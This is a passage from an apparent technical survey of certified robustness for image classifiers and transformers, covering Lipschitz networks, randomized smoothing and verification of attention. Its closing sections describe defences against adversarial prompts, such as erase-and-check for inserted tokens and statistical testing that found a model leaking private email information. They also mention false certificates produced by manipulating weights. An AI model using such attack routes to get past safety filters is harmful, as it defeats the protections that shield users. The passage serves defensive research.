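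Mixing attacks and bounds did improve results at 2/255, and on TinyImageNet at 1/255. SABR and MTL-IBP achieved all the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy, and careful tuning raised both methods above their published results. SABR was generally better for standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy. The older methods had also been undertuned. With better tuning, CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy at 2/255 rose nearly 6 points above the best earlier result.

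Published accuracies are also somewhat too high as predictions for new images, because researchers in this field, including De Palma as well as Kaulen and colleagues, commonly choose settings by their results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images from the training set, every method did worse on the test set.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Kaulen also proposed the VNN-COMP benchmark "Challenging Certified Training", built from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Ladner and colleagues report the results of running α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. The last column is the sum of the certified images and those that timed out, which gives an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy.

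| Dataset and $\varepsilon$ | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
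| | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out. At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the normal one but may be more robust, because the verifier left a seventh of the images unresolved. At 8/255, a perfect verifier would raise certified accuracy by at most 1.34 percentage points. The networks are vulnerable on most images at this perturbation size, so progress has to come from training.

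On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the normal network beats both distillation methods on standard and certified accuracy, without a teacher. Part of its lead over CC-Dist in certified accuracy may come from the verifier's longer time limit, which does not affect standard accuracy. On TinyImageNet, CC-Dist still has the highest standard accuracy. Nobody has yet given distillation the same systematic tuning, so combining the two may improve results further.

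Raising certified accuracy through longer time limits takes a lot of computing time. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the best combinations on CIFAR-10 unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, it reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend training networks that are quick to verify over pursuing a few extra proofs.

### The gap to empirical robustness

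On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, the top model on the RobustBench leaderboard has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. SortNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, has the best certified accuracy in De Palma's comparison, at 40.39%, about 35 points lower.

The switch from attacks to proofs probably accounts for only a small part of this gap, and architecture, scale and training data for more of it. De Palma's adversarially trained seven-layer teacher reached 41.62% under AutoAttack, and its student had a certified accuracy of 35.52%, about 6 points lower. The leaderboard model, which like the teacher has no useful certificates, scores about 34 points higher than the teacher under AutoAttack. But certified training has not yet been shown to benefit from scale in the same way, and at 8/255 the wider network in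 the VNN-COMP table did slightly worse than the normal one.

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is smaller at 2/255. De Palma's teacher reached 73.26% under attack, while the best network in the VNN-COMP table reached 66.04% certified accuracy. The leaderboard model should reach at least about 75% under attack, because the perturbations allowed at 2/255 are a subset of those allowed at 8/255. That would make the gap at least about 9 points.

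Certified training also lowers standard accuracy, and the reduction grows with $\varepsilon$. The normal networks in the VNN-COMP table are about 5 points less accurate than De Palma's teacher networks at 2/255 and 21 points less accurate at 8/255. These experiments cannot show whether a better method could avoid that loss. The answer depends partly on how close together images of different classes are.

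## Certificates from Lipschitz bounds and from random noise

Suppose a network's margin at some input is 2.5, and moving the input by any distance $d$ changes the margin by at most $2d$. The margin then stays positive for every change shorter than 2.5/2 = 1.25. In general, if the margin at $x$ is $m(x)$ and has Lipschitz constant $L$, the safe radius is $m(x)/L$. This argument requires a Lipschitz constant but no relaxation or case splits.

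In the two-input example, the first layer computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, which stretches every Euclidean distance by $\sqrt{2}$. The ReLUs never increase a distance, and the last layer stretches one by at most $\sqrt{2}$, so the product of the bounds is 2. Dividing the margin at the origin, 2.5, by this product gives a radius of 1.25. This radius is exact, because at $(1.25, 0)$ both hidden units equal 1.25 and the margin is zero.

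Often the known Lipschitz constant $L$ is for the whole vector of class scores. For that case, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the Euclidean radius $m(x)/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$. The extra $\sqrt{2}$ is needed because the difference between two scores can change by up to $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as the vector does.

A Euclidean radius of 1.25 doesn't cover the square from the earlier sections, whose corners are about 1.41 from the origin. In the maximum norm, each layer of the example can stretch distances by a factor of up to 2, so the product is 4 and the guaranteed margin on the square is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, the same as the interval bound. The true maximum-norm Lipschitz constant is 2, half the product.

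The error is usually far larger in deep networks. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most to the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, each has constant 2, but together they leave every input unchanged. For ten such pairs, the product is $4^{10}$, over a million, while the true constant is 1.

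Ordinary training also produces networks that really are steep. Brau and colleagues show that the margin of a standard 56-layer network falls from 10.2 to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07 from one CIFAR-10 image, so even a perfect bound could not certify a larger radius there. A network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant gets a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

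### Networks with Lipschitz constant 1

Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by ten, which leaves the certified radius unchanged. Designers therefore fix the constant at 1 and train for a large margin. If every layer has a constant of 1, the product of the layer constants, which bounds the constant of the whole network, is also 1.

Dividing each weight matrix by its largest stretching factor would achieve this, but all other directions would shrink, and after many layers little of the margin might be left. Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because, like rotations and reflections, they preserve the length of every vector. There are three main ways to keep weights orthogonal during training:

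- Add a penalty to the loss for departing from orthogonality. This brings the weights close to orthogonal but doesn't strictly guarantee the constant.
- Compute the weights from unconstrained parameters through a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is $\exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$, which for a 2 by 2 matrix is a rotation whose angle the training can choose freely.
- Start from orthogonal matrices and rotate them slightly at each training step.

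Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) take the third approach in *LipNeXt*. They approximate each small rotation by the first few terms of a series, then replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the training data.

The activation function matters too. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it erases differences between negative numbers. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead sort pairs of values, which keeps both values in each pair. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels and leaves the rest unchanged. ReLU is still usable in some designs. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

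Image networks must also combine neighbouring pixels, usually by convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbourhood. Hu and colleagues proved that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves all distances only if it does nothing but shift the image and possibly flip the sign of its pixel values. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. It omits attention, the central operation of transformers, which has no finite Lipschitz constant.

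A 1-Lipschitz network trained with an ordinary loss may have tiny margins. A common remedy is to subtract $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$ from the correct class's score before computing the loss. To get a low loss, the network must then score the correct class above the others by the margin that a certificate at radius $\varepsilon$ requires.

### Certified accuracy of these networks

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues report for LipNeXt and for BRONet, a leading 1-Lipschitz network from 2025. The last three columns give certified accuracy at three Euclidean radii. Some networks were also trained on images from a generative model.

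| Network | Artificial images | Standard accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million parameters | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These figures are not comparable with the maximum-norm results in the previous section. A Euclidean change of 36/255 spread evenly over all 3,072 values alters each value by only about 0.65 of a brightness step.

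On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters has 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet had reached 40.7% certified accuracy using artificial images. A second LipNeXt network, trained for a radius of 1, certifies 22.4% of images at that radius, compared with 14.2% for an earlier design, but its standard accuracy is only 41.0%.

In a test on 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, which fits theoretical work linking smoothness to network size. On CIFAR-10, networks larger than those in the table's second row gained standard accuracy but lost certified accuracy until Hu and colleagues added artificial images to the training data. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy,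 so each further gain of that size requires doubling the data again.

Each certificate requires only one run of the network, but it is valid only if the Lipschitz constant is right. The power method, a standard way to compute a matrix's largest stretching factor, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a radius. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers exploited flaws in the published code for Leino and colleagues' method. The code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded more often than would be possible if the certificates were valid.

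A certifier that uses exact arithmetic can still issue false certificates if the network itself runs with rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples of this kind to certificates from a formally verified certifier. Someone who controls the weights can make that certifier issue false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact-arithmetic network and separately bounds how far the rounded scores can differ from the exact ones over the whole perturbation set.

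### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with a known Lipschitz property, without inspecting its weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It starts from a base classifier $f$ and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ gives most often:

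$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\bigl[f(x + \delta) = c\bigr], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If the most common class has probability $p > ½$, then $g$ returns that class everywhere within Euclidean distance

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. In the two-input example with the same $\sigma$, noise around the origin makes the margin negative only about 0.64% of the time. That gives a radius of about 1.245, almost the 1.25 of the Lipschitz bound.

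In the original proof, an attacker moves the input from $x$ to $x + \Delta$, which shifts the distribution of noisy inputs by the same amount. The region where $f$ returns the chosen class has probability $p$ under the original distribution. The goal is to find the lowest probability this region could have under the shifted one.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, identifies the worst possible region. It consists of the points $z$ where the new cloud is least dense relative to the old one. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio of densities is

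$$\exp\left(\frac{\Delta \cdot (z - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\Delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which increases steadily in the direction of $\Delta$. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\Delta$. For this region to have probability $p$ under the old cloud, the boundary must be a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. The attacker moves the centre of the cloud towards it by $\|\Delta\|$, so

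$$P\bigl[f(x + \Delta + \delta) = c\bigr] \;\geq\; \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

The right-hand side exceeds ½ when $\|\Delta\| < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which proves the theorem. For a two-class base classifier with this flat boundary, the bound is an equality, so $p$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

Brau and colleagues obtain the same radius from a Lipschitz argument. For any base classifier, applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to a class's probability $p$ gives a function of the input with Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$. The class keeps its majority while this function is positive, so dividing the function's value by its Lipschitz constant gives the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

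### Estimating the probability by sampling

For a large network, $p$ has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' certification algorithm first classifies a small batch of noisy copies of the input, typically 100, to guess the most common class. It then draws $n$ new copies, counts how many receive that class, and computes a lower confidence bound $\underline{p}$, which exceeds the true $p$ with probability at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001. If $\underline{p}$ is above ½, the algorithm returns the class and the radius $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Otherwise it abstains. The second batch has to be new because a class that was the most common in the first batch partly by luck would have an inflated count there.

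If 90,000 of 100,000 copies agree, $\underline{p}$ is about 0.897, and the radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ is 0.63, compared with 0.64 for a probability of exactly 0.9. If all $n$ copies agree, the bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, because a unanimous vote would have a probability below $\alpha$ for any smaller $p$. For 100,000 copies, this bound is about 0.99993 and the radius is about 1.9. The radius is 1.6 for 10,000 copies, and a radius of 2.5 would require about 24 million copies, all in agreement.

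Larger radii therefore need more noise, which hides more of the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this on ImageNet with 10,000 noisy copies of each image. With $\sigma = 0.5$, certified accuracy was 52.4% at radius 1 and zero at radius 2, which is beyond the limit of 1.6 at that noise level. With $\sigma = 1$, it was 37.4% at radius 1 and 24.0% at radius 2.

Their own method uses a second smoothed network to choose $\sigma$ for each image. The certificate is valid if this choice stays constant throughout the certified region, so the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and their failure probabilities add. On ImageNet, the method reached a certified accuracy of 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. The radius 1 result falls between the results for the two fixed noise levels, but the radius 2 result is worse than using $\sigma = 1$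 for every image.

### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

An ordinary classifier performs badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues avoided that training by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise step by step, so they have already learned to estimate the noise in an image. The theorem holds for any base classifier $f$, so $f$ can be the denoiser followed by the classifier.

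A diffusion model takes as input a scaled mixture of image and noise, in which the noise level depends on the step number. The method picks the step whose noise level matches $\sigma$, scales the noisy image accordingly, and subtracts the model's estimate of the noise. It denoises only once, because repeated denoising is slower and can move the image further from the original.

Even a single denoising step leaves errors in the image. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues searched for the noise whose removal most misleads the classifier, then trained the classifier on the resulting images. DensePure, a 2022 method, denoises each noisy copy several times and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions.

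The table lists certified accuracy on ImageNet. The figures for DensePure and for Carlini and colleagues' method, and the times, come from a comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure | 67.0% | 42.2% | 36 minutes |
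| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 64% | 40% | not given |
| One-step diffusion denoising | 54.3% | 29.5% | 26 minutes |
| LipNeXt | 22.4% | not given | one run of the network |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so their 64% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which is too large to tell whether it is better or worse than DensePure's 67.0%. Emmanouilidis and colleagues also list 45.7% at radius 1 for their own, faster method. That figure relies on an estimate of a network's local Lipschitz constant instead of a proven bound, so it isn't a certified accuracy in the usual sense.

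At radius 1, smoothing certifies about three times as many ImageNet images as LipNeXt. Much of this advantage probably arises because smoothing can use large pretrained models, whereas 1-Lipschitz networks need special layers and training from scratch.

### Costs and scope of a smoothed guarantee

Certification with random noise takes a lot of computing time. Even on small CIFAR-10 images, Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds per certificate with 10,000 noisy copies on one graphics card. Researchers therefore rarely certify more than 1,000 test images. An operator who wants only a prediction can use fewer copies, but still has to run the network many times for each one.

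Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. With $\alpha = 0.001$, certifying 10,000 images could produce up to ten false certificates on average. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable for security-critical uses. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the risk, and if the vote is unanimous, it shrinks the radius only slightly. With $\alpha = 10^{-6}$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, 100,000 agreeing copies still give a radius of about 1.8.

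The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier $g$, and the base classifier is as easy to fool as before. A deployed system can only approximate $g$, by taking a vote over a limited number of noisy copies of the input. Near the edge of the certified radius, the correct class may have a probability barely above ½, which a small vote can't reliably distinguish from a tie. Cohen and colleagues' prediction algorithm abstains in such cases, so an attacker inside the radius can cause an abstention, but can cause a wrong answer only with probability $\alpha$ or less.

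### Why maximum-norm radii shrink with dimension

De Palma notes that Lipschitz and smoothing certificates work best for the Euclidean norm. If each of $d$ input values changes by $\varepsilon$, the Euclidean distance is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so a Euclidean radius $R$ guarantees only a maximum-norm radius of $R/\sqrt{d}$. The Euclidean radius of 1.9 from a unanimous vote therefore guarantees a maximum-norm radius of almost 9/255 on CIFAR-10 and about 1.3/255 on an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values.

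Three papers from 2020 showed that changing the noise cannot fix this:

- Yang, Duan and colleagues, in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved that no noise distribution gives useful maximum-norm certificates beyond a radius of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ if the certificate uses only the class probabilities.
- Blum, Dick and colleagues, in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that noise that protects every base classifier at radius $\varepsilon$ must have a standard deviation of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ in 99% of the pixels. For $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on ImageNet, $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ is about 12, while pixel values run only from 0 to 1.
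- Kumar, Levine and colleagues, in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, found the same $1/\sqrt{d}$ limit for a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each pixel. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate.

All three results assume that the only information the certificate uses about the base classifier is how often it returns each class under one kind of noise. A certificate that uses more information can exceed the limit. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) also uses the slope of the class probabilities. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also measures the probabilities under a second noise distribution. Li and colleagues proved that this method can certify a Euclidean radius proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, which gives a maximum-norm radius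 that doesn't shrink with dimension. Their proof assumes that the base classifier is correct on nearly all noisy copies within a certain distance of the image, which a real network may not satisfy.

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) instead reduces the number of pixels that matter. It uses part of the noise budget for a first pass over the image, masks the irrelevant parts, and classifies the rest with less noise. This raised certified accuracy in the maximum norm on ImageNet by less than two percentage points.

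The theorems don't apply to methods that use the network's weights. SortNet, from the previous section, controls the Lipschitz constant directly in the maximum norm, so it does not lose the factor of $\sqrt{d}$.

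## Guarantees for transformers and language models

Transformers depend on attention, which LipNeXt leaves out. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. A series of blocks then updates these vectors. In each block, several attention heads move information between tokens.

To update one token, a head computes a query vector $q$ from that token, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from every token $j$ it can draw on. With vectors of length $d$, it then computes

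$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j a_j v_j.$$

The function that turns the scores $s_j$ into the weights $a_j$ is softmax. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

Each attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the input. If $q$ and $k$ are single numbers between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts their product between −1 and 1. But if both equal the same input $x$, the product is $x^2$, which is never negative. Splitting into cases helps less than it does for a ReLU, because a product remains nonlinear in each case. The output also multiplies attention weights by values.

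Softmax adds a different problem, since its weights must sum to 1 and raising one lowers the others. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in the ranges $[0.5, 0.7]$, $[0.3, 0.5]$ and $[0.2, 0.4]$. If the verifier treats the ranges separately, the first two weights could both be 0.5, so it can't prove that the first is larger. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights can only be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

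### An exact bound for softmax

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of the problem exactly. Suppose bound propagation has found a range $[\ell_j, u_j]$ for each score and a fixed coefficient $c_j$ for the effect of each weight $a_j$ on the margin. The method then computes the smallest value of $\sum_j c_j a_j$ over all scores in those ranges, which the verifier needs.

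Writing $y_j = e^{s_j}$ turns this sum into a ratio:

$$\sum_j c_j a_j = \frac{\sum_j c_j y_j}{\sum_j y_j}.$$

If only $y_i$ changes, the ratio has the form $(c_i y_i + A)/(y_i + D)$, where $A$ and $D$ are constants. Its slope has the same sign as $c_i D - A$ everywhere, so the ratio is smallest at one end of the range of $y_i$. Applying this to each score in turn shows that some combination of endpoints gives the minimum.

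With $K$ tokens there are $2^K$ such combinations, but the verifier only has to check $K + 1$ of them, or 513 for 512 tokens. At the minimum, each token whose coefficient is below the value of the ratio has its highest possible score, and each token whose coefficient is above it has its lowest. The verifier can therefore sort the tokens by coefficient and try each possible cut-off between the two groups.

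Take three tokens with coefficients −1, 1 and 2, and let each $y_j$ lie between 1 and 3. The four candidates are:

| Tokens with the highest score | $y$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 1) | 0.67 |
| First | (3, 1, 1) | 0 |
| First and second | (3, 3, 1) | 0.29 |
| All | (3, 3, 3) | 0.67 |

The exact minimum is 0. Bounding each weight separately gives all three weights a range of 1/7 to 3/5, and the weighted sum a lower bound of $-3/5 + 1/7 + 2/7$, or about −0.17. The weights used in that bound add up to only 0.89, but softmax weights always add up to 1. If the margin were 0.1 plus the weighted sum, the exact method would prove robustness and the separate bounds would not.

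Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method on image classifiers with a single attention layer, which treat patches of the image as tokens. On a classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, with 16 patches and pixel changes of up to 0.03, the method proved robustness for 77.8% of correctly classified images, compared with 20.3% for CROWN. With all ten digits and changes of up to 0.02, it proved robustness for only 12.9%, compared with 3.3% for CROWN.

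On selected small blocks, the method took at most 0.07 seconds per trial, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for α-CROWN and several minutes for branch and bound. α-CROWN still did better on one block, where adjusting the slopes throughout the network helped more than an exact softmax.

No method that uses only the coefficients and the separate score ranges can give a better bound. Improving it requires information that these ranges leave out, such as which scores rise and fall together.

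### Bounding the products

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute the difficulty of verifying transformers to softmax, while Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, attributes it to the product of query and key. Ataei proves that bounding a single attention head is NP-hard, even with only two tokens, if the query can vary and the tokens lie in boxes. With a fixed query, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the exact worst case. The *Vertex-Softmax* theorem supports Ataei's view by showing that softmax is easy to bound exactly once the score ranges are known.

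Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve the linear bounds on products. For $q$ and $k$ between −1 and 1, two planes lie above the product:

$$qk \leq 1 + q - k, \qquad qk \leq 1 - q + k.$$

At $q = 1$, $k = -1$, where the product is −1, the first plane gives 3 and the second gives −1. At $q = -1$, $k = 1$ the planes swap roles. An earlier verifier always used the same plane. Taking the lower of the two everywhere would be tighter, but the result is no longer linear. Liu and colleagues write it as one plane minus a ReLU, then replace the ReLU by its lower line with slope $\alpha$. This gives a blend of the two planes,

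$$qk \leq 1 + (1 - 2\alpha)(q - k), \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1,$$

and the verifier can adjust $\alpha$ for each product by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs.

Ataei uses a semidefinite relaxation, which tracks products between variables, and adds constraints that represent the exponential in softmax. When the perturbation radius halves, the error of his bound falls to about a quarter, while the head's output moves about half as far, so the bound is relatively more accurate for small perturbations. He also proves that methods that bound one operation at a time add up worst cases that may not all occur for the same input.

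The three methods report different quantities, so their results can't be ranked:

| Method | Largest test | Perturbation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | One full transformer block on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images | Every pixel, by up to 0.02 | Certified accuracy of 14.0%, up from 5.6% with CROWN |
| Liu and colleagues | Text classifiers with up to six layers, and TinyBERT, a compact language model | The embedding of one word | Largest proven $\varepsilon$ up to 3.6 times the earlier verifier's |
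| Ataei | Every attention head of GPT-2 small, one at a time | The vectors that the head reads | Bounds typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN |

Only the first row reports the share of inputs proven robust, and that network classified just 70.8% of unaltered images correctly. Ataei's method bounds individual attention heads in a real language model, but a bound on one head doesn't bound the model's answer.

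### The gap to deployed models

Zhang and colleagues verify models up to GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, compared with 124 million for GPT-2 small. On GPT-2 medium they certify 41.1% of cases, taking about 2,700 seconds per input. The true share of robust cases could be as high as 90.9%, the upper bound set by a search for counterexamples. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the verifier CORA to models including Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, but only one block at a time. CORA represents the possible values by a zonotope, the set of all points given by a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) also uses zonotopes, for fairness certificates.

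GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, has 671 billion, about 1,900 times as many as GPT-2 medium. Parameter counts are a poor guide to verification difficulty, but other evidence also suggests that models this large would be hard to verify, since α,β-CROWN failed to settle many problems on vision transformers with only 70,000 parameters.

Memory is another limit. Standard bound-propagation programs need all their weight and relaxation matrices on one graphics processor, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapt two techniques from training large models to spread these matrices over several processors. This lets larger networks fit in memory but doesn't tighten the bounds.

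### Why a ball around an embedding says little about meaning

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel brightness can, and most points near a word's embedding don't correspond to any word. Zhang and colleagues use perturbation radii of 0.001 to 0.002, which they estimate to be 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so their perturbation set contains no text other than the original.

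A larger ball would contain other words, but not necessarily ones with similar meanings. Words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences, while a good paraphrase may be far away or have a different number of words. Liu and colleagues suggest that a certified $\varepsilon$ can relieve concerns about synonyms, but it does so only for synonyms whose embeddings lie inside the ball. *NLP verification* (2025) calls this mismatch between geometric regions and the meaning of sentences the "embedding gap", and proposes ways to measure it and to build regions that fit meaning better.

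Limiting the Lipschitz constant with respect to embeddings has the same problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) adds that this limit weakens the sharp contrasts between attention weights that a model needs to pick out one token.

A verifier also cannot test every text, because GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that a sound verifier that can only query the model may need to try all of them. A guarantee over texts therefore needs a set of texts with some structure that a proof can use.

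### Guarantees over edits to a text

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, which protects a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The procedure runs the filter on the full prompt and on the versions with the last 1, 2, and so on up to $d$ tokens erased, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If someone adds up to $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, one of these versions is the original prompt, so the procedure is guaranteed to block the altered prompt if the filter flags the original on its own.

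The proof doesn't depend on the size or design of the filter, but the number of times the filter must run grows quickly with the range of edits covered. For a prompt of 100 tokens, covering up to 20 tokens added at the end takes 21 runs. Covering one inserted block of up to 20 tokens anywhere takes about 1,800, and covering three tokens inserted at separate places takes about 167,000. Each extra run also adds a chance of blocking a safe prompt by mistake.

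The guarantee doesn't cover a rewording of the harmful prompt, or a harmful prompt that the filter misses in its original form. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that it certifies a wrapper around the language model, not the model's own computation.

Randomized smoothing can also cover edits if random deletion of words replaces Gaussian noise, as in *RS-Del* (2023). Suppose the procedure deletes each word with probability $q$ and a classifier labels what is left. If someone changes $r$ words, the original and the changed text look identical whenever all $r$ words are deleted, which happens with probability $q^r$. If the original label has probability $p$ before the change, its probability afterwards is at least

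$$p - (1 - q^r).$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.9$, this lower bound is about 0.56 for four changed words and 0.49 for five. Because the bound stays above 0.5 for four words, no four changes can alter the majority label. The same bound covers inserted and removed words. But the classifier receives only a tenth of the words on average, and estimating $p$ takes many runs per text. The method also needs a small set of labels to vote on, so it suits filters better than open-ended answers.

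### Statistical guarantees over prompts

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often a language model misbehaves on random prompts. Lumos is a programming language for describing the distribution of prompts. The user builds a graph whose nodes might be questions or facts, with edges between related ones. The program draws random parts of the graph, turns them into prompts, and checks each response against a stated requirement. A standard formula converts the number of acceptable responses into a confidence interval for the true probability of an acceptable response.

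The method needs no access to the weights, so it works on models of any size. Chaudhary and colleagues found that the vision-language model Qwen-VL had at least a 90% chance of giving an unsafe or incorrect response for driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. They also found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under a distribution of adversarial prompts.

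These results are strong evidence of flaws, because a high average failure rate means failures exist and are easy to find. A low failure rate is weaker evidence of safety. If a model passes on all of 1,000 random prompts, the 95% interval for its failure rate extends to about 0.37%, or 3,700 failures in a million prompts. If it fails on one prompt in a million, a sample of 1,000 will miss that prompt 99.9% of the time, but anyone who knows the prompt can use it every time. The interval also doesn't apply to prompts from a different distribution, such as those next year's users will write.

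Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certification gives the strongest guarantees attainable for real deployments, because proofs based on a model's weights don't scale and some failures are inevitable among so many possible inputs. That seems right for broad properties such as safe conversation, which are also hard to specify. But the claim is too strong in general, since the erase-and-check filter gives a worst-case guarantee for a narrower property, regardless of the size of the model it protects.

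### Using an understanding of the network to shorten the proof

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses such explanations to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers that had learned to output the largest number in a short list. These bounds cover accuracy over all possible lists and do not guarantee robustness around any particular list.

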